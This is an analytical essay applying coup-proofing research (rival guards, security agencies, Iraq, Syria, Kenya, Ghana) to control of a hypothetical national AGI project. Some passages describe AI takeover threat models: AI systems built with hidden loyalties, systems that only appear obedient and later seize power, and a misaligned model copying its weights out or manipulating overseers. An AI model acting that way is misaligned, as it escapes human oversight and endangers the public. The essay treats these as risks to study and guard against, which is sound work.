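# Counterbalancing Security Forces to Prevent Coups, Applied to Control of a National AGI Project

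## Coups, coup-proofing and control of a national AGI project

Counterbalancing means dividing a state's armed power among separate forces that can resist one another. A ruler who fears the army raises a second one, arms a palace guard, or sets several security services to watch each other, so that officers planning a coup would have to contend with other armed forces. Political scientists have studied the practice for decades, mostly in states with weak institutions. It might also apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. If a state ran a project to build AGI, would splitting control among several agencies stop one person or group from seizing the project, and how much less competent and less safe would the split make it?

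### Coups and the measures rulers take against them

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state to take executive power. In August 1991, for instance, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to a holiday residence and declared a state of emergency. Their attempt collapsed within three days. One widely used count lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. Fewer than 3 per cent of the attempts took place in Europe.

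In a self-coup, a leader who holds office lawfully moves to keep or extend power unlawfully. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did so with the army's support in April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution. Coups and self-coups need separate treatment because troops who always obey the president will not stage a coup but will carry out a self-coup if ordered to.

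Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to happen or to succeed. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth, 2016), a review of the research, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who promoted Iraqi officers mainly for political loyalty and at times punished competent ones so that they would not become too strong. Rulers can reduce officers' ability to stage a coup, or they can reduce officers' desire for one, usually by giving them money and privileges. The review uses the term "coup-proofing" only for measures that reduce ability, and it reports a consensus that giving officers more money and privileges tends to backfire. Well-funded officers are better placed to take over, and they may strike when they suspect that the money is about to stop.

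Counterbalancing limits plotters' ability to carry out a coup. Muammar Gaddafi, for example, built a large security apparatus in parallel to the Libyan army. Such a force is a counterweight because it is outside the main chain of command and can resist a seizure of power by other forces. Even if its members do not love the ruler, it hinders plotters when they cannot count on it to join them or stay in barracks.

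### The dilemma behind coup-proofing

Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, stated the underlying problem in its usual form. A military must be strong enough to do whatever the civilian government asks, and obedient enough to do only what the government authorises. These demands conflict because a force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over. Sudduth describes the dilemma for a ruler with rebels to fight: an army that can defeat the rebels can also carry out a coup, but weakening the army to prevent a coup leaves it less able to fight the rebels.

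The framers of the US Constitution faced the same difficulty. They responded by making the elected president commander in chief and giving Congress the power to declare war and to raise, support and make rules for the armed forces (Brooks 2025, *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*). Counterbalancing goes further than this division of authority by dividing the military itself.

Established democracies have mostly relied on norms to keep the military under civilian control. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) concluded from the American record that the most important is the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. Officers who accept it carry out an elected leader's decision even when they think it is mistaken. This norm protects strongly against coups, but much less against a leader who gives unlawful orders, because it trains officers to defer.

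A national AGI project would present a government with the same dilemma as a strong army. The project would be useful to the state for work such as weapons design, cyber attack and strategic planning, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation focused on the effects of advanced AI, lists these abilities among those that would help a small group take power. A government could keep the project too weak to threaten anyone, but then it would have little reason to run one.

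The AGI version of the problem may also be harder than the military one. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to march and officials to process orders, and any of them may refuse. It attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Replacing those soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person would remove the people who hold this norm. This argument is a forecast about AI that surpasses top human experts and that institutions use on a large scale, and it depends on how far governments let AI replace people in these roles.

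Brooks partly answers the objection that a data centre has no troops. According to Brooks, scholars of civil-military relations presume that only the military has the tools of mass coercion, but cyber attacks, AI and dependence on networked computers have made that doubtful. One of Brooks's examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, the small team that Elon Musk led in early 2025. Its members took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the US federal government, and within weeks they had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars of spending. The episode is good evidence of how much a few people can do through administrative systems. But they had the president's authority, so it is rather weak evidence that they could have done the same against the president's wishes.

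### What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a state-run or state-directed programme to build and use AGI. The United States does not have one. As of December 2026, companies build frontier AI, governments increasingly direct its release and use, and a single state project remains a proposal.

The proposal entered official debate in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the smartest people at every task, which is a much higher bar. They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding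 for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked it to have the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which requires American suppliers to fill orders for those items ahead of others.

The recommendation covers money and priority, but it does not specify which agency would run the programme or any check on that agency. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to the others, said it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had done with industry. He added that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said that most people would rather see the capability in the hands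 of the US government than of China's. His answer treats the US government as a single owner and does not address who inside it would hold the capability.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more drastic version, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. A possible legal route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defence. A president who controlled the distribution of computing hardware could leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility is disputed, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no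 position on whether to centralise, but proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse key decisions, and lists internal power grabs among the emergencies the project should plan for.

Congress has not created the programme. In the later *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commission asked Congress to consider a different central body, an "economic statecraft entity" that would merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers topics including the AI tech stack, the layers of technology on which AI systems depend.

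The debate over state control of AI has intensified outside government. Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state should expropriate the AI companies because a few oligarchs hold a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding themselves in the security state. Adam Thierer opposes state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and says demands for central management or ownership accompany every major technological revolution. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

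The choice between contracts and direct control affects who could seize the project. Under contracts, company executives would still run model training and the machines the models run on, while officials held the budget and the power to direct the work. Under direct control, officials would hold all of these powers. Dividing the project among agencies would therefore look quite different in the two cases, and under contracts it might leave the most important people outside the agencies.

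### Four possible seizers

A seizure occurs when one person or group gains effective control of the project, or uses the project to take control of the state. A takeover of the project could come well before a takeover of the state, and might not be visible from outside. Forethought expects the main danger to come from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. For a national project, the list should also include intelligence agencies and the AI systems themselves.

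The project's leaders would have the best technical access. Forethought illustrates the danger with an invented "Project Prometheus", a US programme of 2030 that puts frontier AI development and computing power under one authority. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director, then orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty into every later generation. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's abilities have surpassed everyone else's. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on its models, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it shows that divided control would have to take effect when the director dismisses the last people able to see what the systems are learning, long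 before the robots are used.

A military or intelligence agency most closely resembles the plotters in the coup literature, because it would have armed people, a chain of command and a habit of secrecy. It might well be inside the project from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If so, some security agency would probably guard the buildings and networks, which would give it access to them. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Counterbalancing is meant to prevent plotters from doing that, so its lessons apply most directly here.

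Counterbalancing applies poorly when the threat is the head of government. Rulers adopt it to protect themselves and choose the commanders of the rival forces, and nothing in the method protects the state from the ruler. A president who turned the project against the courts, the legislature or the voters would be carrying out a self-coup, possibly with every agency obeying what looked like a lawful chain of command. In one route to a self-coup that Forethought describes, a military under pressure to deploy quickly trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

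Unlike the weapons used in past coups, AI systems can have goals of their own. A misaligned system pursues goals its builders did not intend. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful one might escape control before its training was complete, by copying its weights to outside machines or manipulating its overseers. Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear obedient. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. Rivalry between agencies keeps human forces from joining together because their members have careers, budgets and lives to lose. It is an open question whether AI systems in two agencies would be rivals in any such sense, especially if both ran on the same model.

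No single body of research covers coups, coup-proofing and control of a national AGI project. Coup scholars have evidence about what human forces do when a ruler divides them, but it comes mainly from regimes unlike the United States, and by Sudduth's account the statistical studies of counterbalancing disagree about whether it works. Writers on AI and power have arguments about what future systems could do but no cases to study, since no state has yet run an AGI project. The two groups have had little contact. Forethought advises governments to "coup-proof" any single project, and to avoid centralising at all unless other risks require it, but its advice doesn't take account of the mixed results in the coup research. Any answer therefore has to draw on both groups' work and infer how findings about human forces apply to AI. That inference is small for a rival security service equipped with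 AI, but much larger when the comparison is between a palace guard and a second copy of the same model in another ministry.

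## How rival security forces obstruct a coup

Much of the thinking about rival forces goes back to three regimes that survived in a region full of coups: the Saudi monarchy, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Hafez al-Asad's Syria, which Quinlivan (1999) compared in *Coup-Proofing*. There were 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Asad took power in November 1970 and still held it when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam, president since 1979, had stayed in office despite a heavy defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

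Quinlivan credits their survival to five measures that all three regimes took. They gave sensitive posts to people with special ties to the ruler, built a second army beside the regular one, set up several security agencies that watched the army and each other, trained regular officers well, and funded all of this. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, objects that many early studies of counterbalancing looked only at rulers who used it and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing kept them there. The objection applies to Quinlivan's article, since all three of his regimes survived. The article is therefore a much better guide to how such a system works than to whether it kept these rulers in power.

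### The five measures

Each regime rested on what Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", a group whose members are willing to act together. These groups were small. The Saudi royal family made up about 0.2 per cent of the country's population, and Saddam's tribe about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's. The Alawites, Asad's religious minority, were about 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves, a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers, roughly the lower ranks of one division. A ruler can therefore fill a guard and the key commands with trusted people, but has to recruit a large army from the rest of the population.

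The parallel military exists to offset that large army. It must be able to engage, and perhaps defeat, any disloyal troops that reach the few places that matter in a coup. It does not need to match the army in size or be able to win a civil war. In Saudi Arabia this force is the National Guard, which recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. The Saudis put the regular army in military cities near the borders and the guard's main garrisons between the army and the capital.

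A security agency can bring down a regime simply by not doing its job, whereas an army endangers the regime by acting against it. Quinlivan compares overlapping agencies to a market with many sellers and one buyer. Each agency has to keep proving its worth to the ruler, and one way to do so is to report on the others. The danger of relying on one agency became clear in Iraq in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the ruling Baath Party's only security chief, came close to carrying out a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime then created more agencies. In Syria, several agencies had direct access to Asad, who reportedly accepted telephone calls from only a handful of people, perhaps three or four security chiefs.

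Quinlivan argues that training regular officers well can help prevent coups, because a skilled officer plans for the worst case, in which the parallel force fights and the plotters have to beat it. Such an officer will want several times that force's combat power, so the plot has to include more units, people and messages, which gives the security agencies more chances to find it. Skilled officers also like detailed plans, which take time to prepare and leave traces. The argument is plausible, but it works only where there is a parallel force to worry about, since without one, better training would mostly make officers more capable of carrying out a coup.

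Rulers used money both to fund the extra forces and to keep them loyal. Saudi Arabia and Iraq had oil revenue for this, and pay in the Saudi National Guard also served as a subsidy to loyal tribes. Syria, which was poorer, relied more on privileges, such as import licences, and on letting its security officials smuggle, which gave those officials a strong reason to protect their positions.

### Iraq, force by force

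When the Baath Party took power in a coup in July 1968, it feared the regular army more than any other force. The party purged officers it distrusted and made its own members regular officers. By the late 1990s the army had three armoured, three mechanised and twelve infantry divisions, far more than any other Iraqi force.

The party's first counterweight was the Popular Army, a militia under party leaders. It grew to perhaps 650,000 people during the war with Iran in the 1980s. But its members had light weapons and little training, and its units often collapsed under Iranian attack. It guarded rear areas and helped with internal security, though it could hardly have stopped an armoured division.

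The Republican Guard was the more serious obstacle. Before 1968 it was a small force in the capital, and Saddam restaffed it with Baathists and then increasingly with men from Tikrit, his home town. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the guard was at most a large brigade, and the regime kept it out of the initial invasion. Commanders sent it to help take the Iranian city of Khorramshahr that autumn, but a unit returned to Baghdad to protect the regime.

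During the war, the guard expanded from about seven brigades in 1986 to 28 after a March 1987 meeting at which Iraq's leaders reportedly discussed the possibility of defeat. Tikrit could not supply that many soldiers, so the regime transferred capable officers from the army, drafted college students and recruited from many communities. The guard became Iraq's best fighting force, and its loyalty now depended less on kinship and more on pay, screening and privilege.

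After the Gulf War, Saddam added the Special Republican Guard to protect the core of the regime from every other force, including the ordinary Republican Guard. Officials picked its members from the surviving guard divisions for reliability. It had four brigades in the late 1990s. There were also two brigades of special forces. The Military Security Service, an independent agency of about 5,000 people, was large enough to place agents in every formation and at every level of the armed forces.

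A regular division commander who wanted to take Baghdad in the late 1990s would have had to hide the plan from security agents inside the division, persuade other commanders to help without knowing which of them would report the plot, and get past the Republican Guard and then the Special Republican Guard. Each obstacle could be overcome, but a coup required overcoming all of them.

The system came under great strain in March 1991, when parts of the defeated army rose against Saddam near Basra and much of the south joined them. Baghdad stayed quiet, with the police at their posts and at least two Republican Guard brigades in the area. Quinlivan also attributes the calm partly to the government's control of food and to the many residents whose jobs depended on the regime. Because the episode was also a popular uprising, it is weaker evidence of whether the guard could have stopped a coup than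 of how many armed units still obeyed Saddam after a disaster.

### Coordination: plotters cannot judge who will join

A small group starts most coups, and the outcome depends on what the rest of the armed forces do. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) examines how officers outside the plot choose a side. Singh wrote in a post for Good Authority, a political science site, that the research included 300 hours of interviews with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and a statistical analysis of every attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000.

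Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, people want to do what others are doing, so their choices depend on what they expect from one another, as Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, explains. An officer who backs the losing side may face prison or execution. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They looked for the side likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

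Plotters go for the radio station so they can announce that they have already won, as Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*. If enough officers believe the announcement, they stop resisting and the coup succeeds. According to Singh, the coup leaders in Moscow in August 1991 had much more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament.

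Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, builds a formal model in which officers want to join a coup only if others join too. Little adds that surviving one attempt shows everyone that a regime is fairly strong. Officers may then stay out of later attempts however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to do the same.

Counterbalancing makes this game harder for plotters because it removes the easy ways of finding out what others will do. Officers in one army meet often without raising suspicion. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, summarizing De Bruin's argument, notes that leaders of separate forces rarely meet. Plotters may therefore have to move first and hope for public declarations of support from commanders they have no agreement with. Sudduth adds that rulers often restrict communication and joint training between branches, which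 leaves officers with even fewer contacts outside their own force.

Approaching more people also raises the risk of exposure. If, for example, each unit the plotters approached brought an independent 5 per cent chance that someone would report them, approaching four units would give a 19 per cent chance of exposure, and approaching ten would give 40 per cent. Real risks would not be independent, and a commander from a rival force is probably more likely to report the plot than a friend from the academy.

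Orbach, a critic of Singh's theory, points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that ideology mattered more elsewhere. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some senior generals leaned towards them, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Few officers could defy a ruler they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh would advise, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, and attributed this to their influence over what other officers believe. But senior generals usually command more troops, so the finding would also fit the older view of a coup as a battle.

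These objections don't refute the basic idea, but they suggest that officers' expectations depend on actual loyalties and weapons as well as on announcements. Separate forces also make it hard to agree on a coup beforehand, but once one is under way, the commander of a palace guard can still decide that the plotters have won and join them. The ruler therefore needs the guard to have some reason to resist.

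### Resistance: a counterweight has something to lose

According to De Bruin, as reported by The Strategy Bridge, counterweights have an incentive not to support a coup because they expect to be demoted under a new regime. New rulers have cause to fear a force that the old ruler built for protection, since the ousted leader might use it to stage a rebellion. They are therefore likely to disband it or reduce its status. They could promise not to, but the force has little reason to believe a promise that the new rulers can break once they are secure.

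A simple inequality illustrates the choice. It is a teaching device and does not come from the coup literature. A counterweight does better by resisting when

p × V + (1 − p) × L − C > A

Here p is the chance that the coup fails if the counterweight resists. V is what its members have if the present ruler survives, L is what they have left if they fight and lose, and C is the toll of fighting in lives, money and reluctance to shoot at fellow soldiers. A is what they can expect from the new regime if they stand aside. For simplicity, the coup always succeeds if they stand aside.

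Suppose V is 100, L is 0 and C is 10. If the plotters could credibly offer the force nearly its old position, so that A is 80, the force would be better off resisting only if the chance of defeating the coup were above 90 per cent. If the force expects demotion and A is 20, a chance above 30 per cent is enough. If its members expect the same treatment whether they fight or not, A is 0 and the threshold drops to 10 per cent.

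Iraq came close to that last case. Quinlivan argues that taking part in the regime's crimes bound the security services to it, because their members knew they could not change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived. Securing loyalty this way does terrible harm, since the ruler does it by involving the force in repression.

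The chance p depends on weapons, position, and what other forces do. A guard that expects the army to stay neutral has a much better chance than one that expects the whole army to join the coup. Resistance can in turn disrupt the plotters' coordination. If a guard starts firing in the middle of the capital, nobody can believe the coup is already over, and officers who were about to join it may wait. Even without defeating the plotters, the guard may be able to hold out long enough to discredit their claim to have won, and that may be sufficient.

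The inequality treats the force as one person, which makes resistance look more likely than it is. All its members benefit if the coup is stopped, but only those who fight bear the risk, so each would rather someone else did the fighting. Several counterbalancing forces can have the same problem if each waits for the others to act. Adding forces gives plotters more potential opponents, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will act first.

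Syria had a standoff of this kind in 1984, when the threat came from one of the regime's own counterweights. Asad had created the Defence Companies to protect the regime from the army and put his brother Rifaat in command. After Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat had four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought the Special Forces and part of an armoured division into the capital to reinforce the Republican Guard, and they took up positions on the night of 26 February. On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into the city in force. The confrontation ended when the brothers met face to face and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

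Quinlivan seems right to take the crisis as evidence that parallel forces can prevent a rapid seizure of power. But Asad was alive, had chosen commanders with personal ties to him, and could bargain with Rifaat as a brother. After the crisis, Asad sent Rifaat abroad and reduced the Defence Companies to a regular army division with ordinary army pay, so members of any Syrian counterweight could see what their force might lose if it ended up on the wrong side.

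### What makes a force a real counterweight

To obstruct a coup, a second armed force first needs its own line of command. In an interview published as Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says the crucial feature is that the force reports to the regime independently of the military chain of command, for example through an interior ministry or directly to the executive. A defence minister who commands both the army and the second force could join a plot and order the second force to stay in barracks.

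A rival force also needs its own recruits and interests. According to De Bruin, presidential guards, secret police and militias develop organisational interests distinct from the army's over time, which give them something to defend. A guard made up of officers on short postings from the army would have less to lose, because its members could return to their old careers after a coup. This separation from the army can erode. As the Iraqi Republican Guard grew and recruited more widely, it became more like a second regular army, and Saddam then felt he needed another guard inside it. A force with strong interests of its own can also use its weapons for its own ends, as Rifaat's did.

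Quinlivan holds that the rival force should be a true military force with the same equipment as regular units, so that plotters take it into account and its own members believe they can face the army. The sociologist Morris Janowitz had expected paramilitary police to balance armies, but Quinlivan notes that this did not happen where the army had heavy weapons. Syria gave its new T-72 tanks first to the units around Damascus, which helped against a coup but was a disadvantage in war.

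Finally, the rival force has to be near the places plotters need to take. A coup can be over in hours, so a strong force several days' march away may arrive too late. Rulers can also keep the regular forces from getting close. Saudi Arabia, for example, limited the fuel for its air force's training flights, which limited their range.

Apart from geography, these conditions are mostly about independence, and an agency can easily look more independent on an organisation chart than it is. An agency with its own minister and building might still depend on the army for fuel, communications or replacements, in which case the army could stop it without a fight. Applying this to an AGI project is a fairly direct inference. Before calling an agency a counterweight, one would have to ask who could switch off its computers or replace its staff.

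### How researchers measure counterbalancing

Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, whose 2003 article did much to start the statistical study of coup risk, compared countries using two measures: the number of rival military and paramilitary organisations, and the ratio of paramilitary to regular forces. A guard of 500 adds as much to the first measure as one of 50,000. The ratio accounts for size but combines all paramilitary forces, so one large force scores the same as five small ones with the same total strength.

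Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, use a measure that combines number and size. It comes from research on elections, where political scientists use it to count the effective number of parties. Researchers list every organisation able to take part in ground combat, including paramilitary ones, and work out each one's share of the total personnel. They include regular troops and active reserves but leave out standing reserves. The formula is

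effective number of forces = 1/Σs²

where s is each force's share of personnel and Σ means adding up the squares. The sum is the chance that two soldiers picked at random belong to the same force. Its inverse is the number of equal-sized forces that would give the same chance. A country with one force scores 1, and a country with three equal forces scores 3.

Suppose that an army has 60 per cent of a country's security personnel, a militarised police force has 30 per cent and a presidential guard has 10 per cent. The squares of these shares (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01) add up to 0.46, so the effective number of forces is 1 divided by 0.46, or about 2.2. The three forces are so unequal that personnel are divided only a little more than they would be between two forces of the same size. Belkin and Schofer's approach would give a count of three and, if the police and guard are both classed as paramilitary,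 a ratio of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Sudduth notes that Jonathan Powell got different results from a ratio and an effective number in the same 2012 article.

All these measures omit most of what makes a counterweight effective. Headcount does not show whether a force has its own command, tanks or barracks near the palace. The effective number is especially insensitive to small elite units. A guard with 2 per cent of the personnel beside an army with 98 per cent gives a score of 1.04, while an army alone scores 1. By this measure, Iraq's huge but weak Popular Army would have counted for far more than the single Republican Guard brigade on which Saddam relied in 1980. The measures also exclude intelligence agencies that cannot fight on the ground, even though these may detect a plot before any soldier moves.

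Capozza's *When Coups Win* gives a theoretical reason not to judge a force's strength by its headcount. In its model, an actor's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers alone add nothing. That is probably too strong for real coups, where a larger guard can hold more buildings, but the model fits Quinlivan's description of Baghdad and Damascus better than a count of soldiers does.

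A state can also score high for reasons unrelated to coups. Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that a state may divide its forces simply to make its security sector more specialised. For example, a rural police force with military weapons raises the effective number even if no one meant it to resist the army.

De Bruin tried to measure these conditions more directly by collecting information on individual forces. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) describes the resulting State Security Forces dataset, which covers 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It draws on more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, and records who supervises each force, how the state staffs and equips it, and where it deploys. Researchers can use these details to exclude forces that could not plausibly stop a coup. They can also test whether coordination or resistance matters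 more, and *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) concluded that it is mainly resistance.

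## Evidence on whether counterbalancing prevents coups

The evidence that counterbalancing helps defeat coup attempts is much stronger than the evidence that it deters them. De Bruin tested both effects using the State Security Forces dataset and case studies of sixteen coup attempts. Attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed but no less common. In the year after a ruler created a new security force, an attempt became more likely.

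### Coups fail more often

Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge. De Bruin concludes from these attempts that resistance matters more than difficulty in coordinating. Sixteen attempts are too few to estimate any rate reliably, but close study of a coup can at least establish who fought whom.

Army strength probably does not explain the result. It could if rulers tended to counterbalance where the army is weak and weak armies' coups tended to fail, but De Bruin found that army strength correlates only weakly with both counterbalancing and coup success.

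*Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012), a doctoral dissertation, estimated the effect of counterbalancing in 151 states from 1962 to 2008, using two linked equations. The first estimates the chance of at least one coup attempt in a given country and year. The second estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, accounting for the fact that plotters choose when to strike. If counterweights deter the weakest plots, the remaining attempts will be stronger, so a simple comparison of success rates would make counterweights look less useful than they are.

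Powell then worked out how the chance that a coup attempt succeeds changes when a state moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile on a measure of counterbalancing. It fell from 69 to 36 per cent on an index that combines the number of rival forces with their personnel. A similar increase in the number of forces able to fight on the ground cut it from 77 to 22 per cent. When Powell used the paramilitary share of all personnel instead, it fell by 31 per cent of its starting value. None of these measures had a statistically significant effect on whether officers attempted a coup, which matches what De Bruin found with different data.

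The direction of the effect is more reliable than any one figure, because the figures are less precise than they look. Data for the combined index stop in 1986, and Powell lost 49 countries and more than 71 per cent of the observations by using it. Powell notes that three quarters of the values in the original version of that index are interpolated, meaning researchers estimated them from other years. The drop in coup success is also more than twice as large on one measure as on another.

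Even so, these estimates allow a rough calculation. A ruler's yearly chance of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so a counterweight that makes coups less likely to succeed leaves the ruler worse off only if it also makes attempts considerably more frequent. If the chance of success falls from 69 to 36 per cent, attempts would have to become more than about 1.9 times as frequent. If it falls by 31 per cent, the threshold is about 1.45 times. This calculation leaves out the harm that follows failed coups. De Bruin points out that after the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan purged the military and the public service, arrested political opponents and shut down media organisations.

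Unlike counterbalancing, military spending predicted coup attempts in Powell's dissertation. Raising spending per soldier from the 20th to the 80th percentile lowered the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the consensus Sudduth describes, that paying officers more tends to backfire. Rich states also spend more per soldier, so the effect of spending is hard to separate from that of wealth. When Powell left military spending out of the equations, national income became a significant predictor of attempts in most of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that a ruler should buy off the army, but it does suggest that officers' grievances affect whether they attempt a coup and that the forces around them affect whether it succeeds.

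### Kenya, 1982

De Bruin's book uses three cases to show how counterbalancing affects the outcome of a coup: Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under King Hassan II, and Panama under Manuel Noriega. In Kenya, members of the air force took over air bases near Nairobi and the national radio station on 1 August 1982. They announced, much as Singh's theory implies coup plotters should, that they had overthrown the government.

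Loyal army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force outside the army, didn't believe it and retook the station and the city within a day or so. Powell puts the unit at about a quarter of the size of the regular army and cites a description of it as able to crush the army single-handedly. Moi stayed in office for another twenty years.

However, this case does not clearly show that counterbalancing works, because much of the army also opposed the coup, and the air force might have lost even without the General Service Unit. A different coup-proofing measure may also have helped cause the attempt. According to Powell, Moi was replacing officers and soldiers from other ethnic groups with members of his own group, the Kalenjin, and the air force, which was still mostly Luo and Kikuyu, rebelled in response.

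### Ghana, 1966

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, was less successful. He tried to expand his existing guard, the President's Own Guard Regiment, and planned a new national militia to offset the army. According to an extract from De Bruin's book in The Page 99 Test's *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (2020), army officers feared that the guard and the militia were first steps towards abolishing the army, and resented losing money and recruits to other forces. In February 1966 they overthrew Nkrumah to protect their position.

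A counterweight may be most dangerous while it is still being built. Officers can see what they are about to lose, and they have reason to act before the new force has the weapons and men to stop them. Nkrumah's guard, whose members stood to lose their position, fought at the presidential compound but was too weak to save the government. The officers who overthrew him had other complaints, including the state of the economy, so the planned militia was probably not the coup's only cause.

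De Bruin compared Ghana with Sierra Leone, Cuba and Mali, where rulers also built counterweights in the 1960s and early 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police forces and kept power. Modibo Keita in Mali built a popular militia, and the army removed him in 1968. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin found a similar pattern after dividing the statistical data by type of force. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant relationship with that risk.

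There are plausible explanations for the difference, though they are guesses. A mass militia looks like a replacement for the army because it competes for the same recruits and rifles. An intelligence service threatens officers personally because part of its job is to report on them, but it may have no troops to stop them. Militarised police also do ordinary police work, so the ruler can give a less alarming reason for hiring them. The lack of a significant relationship for guards and police does not prove that they are safe, because there may be too few new forces of each type to detect an effect. In Ghana, the expansion of a presidential guard was part of what alarmed the army.

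### Which comes first, the counterweight or the danger

Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* (2015) summarizes a 2015 conference paper in which De Bruin found that counterbalancing "frequently backfires" by provoking the coups it is meant to prevent. In the later book, De Bruin still argues that new counterweights cause coup attempts, but concedes that rulers who are already in danger may be more likely both to build a counterweight and to face a coup, and that the data cannot rule out this explanation.

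This concession matters because there is independent evidence that the rulers who counterbalance are the ones who fear coups. Sudduth cites a comparison of Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who feared a coup and created paramilitary forces, with North Vietnam, whose leaders felt safe and loosened their political control of the army. Belkin and Schofer concluded that leaders who see a high risk of a coup almost always divide their forces.

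Comparing rulers who have counterweights with rulers who don't can be misleading, because rulers in more danger of a coup may be more likely to build them. Suppose that endangered rulers face a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and secure rulers face 2 per cent. Only the endangered rulers build counterweights, which reduce their risk to 7 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find attempts 3.5 times as common among rulers with counterweights, even though the counterweights had reduced the risk. Adjusting for poverty, type of regime and past coups should narrow the gap, but researchers cannot adjust for dangers they don't know about, such as one that a loyal general privately reported to the ruler.

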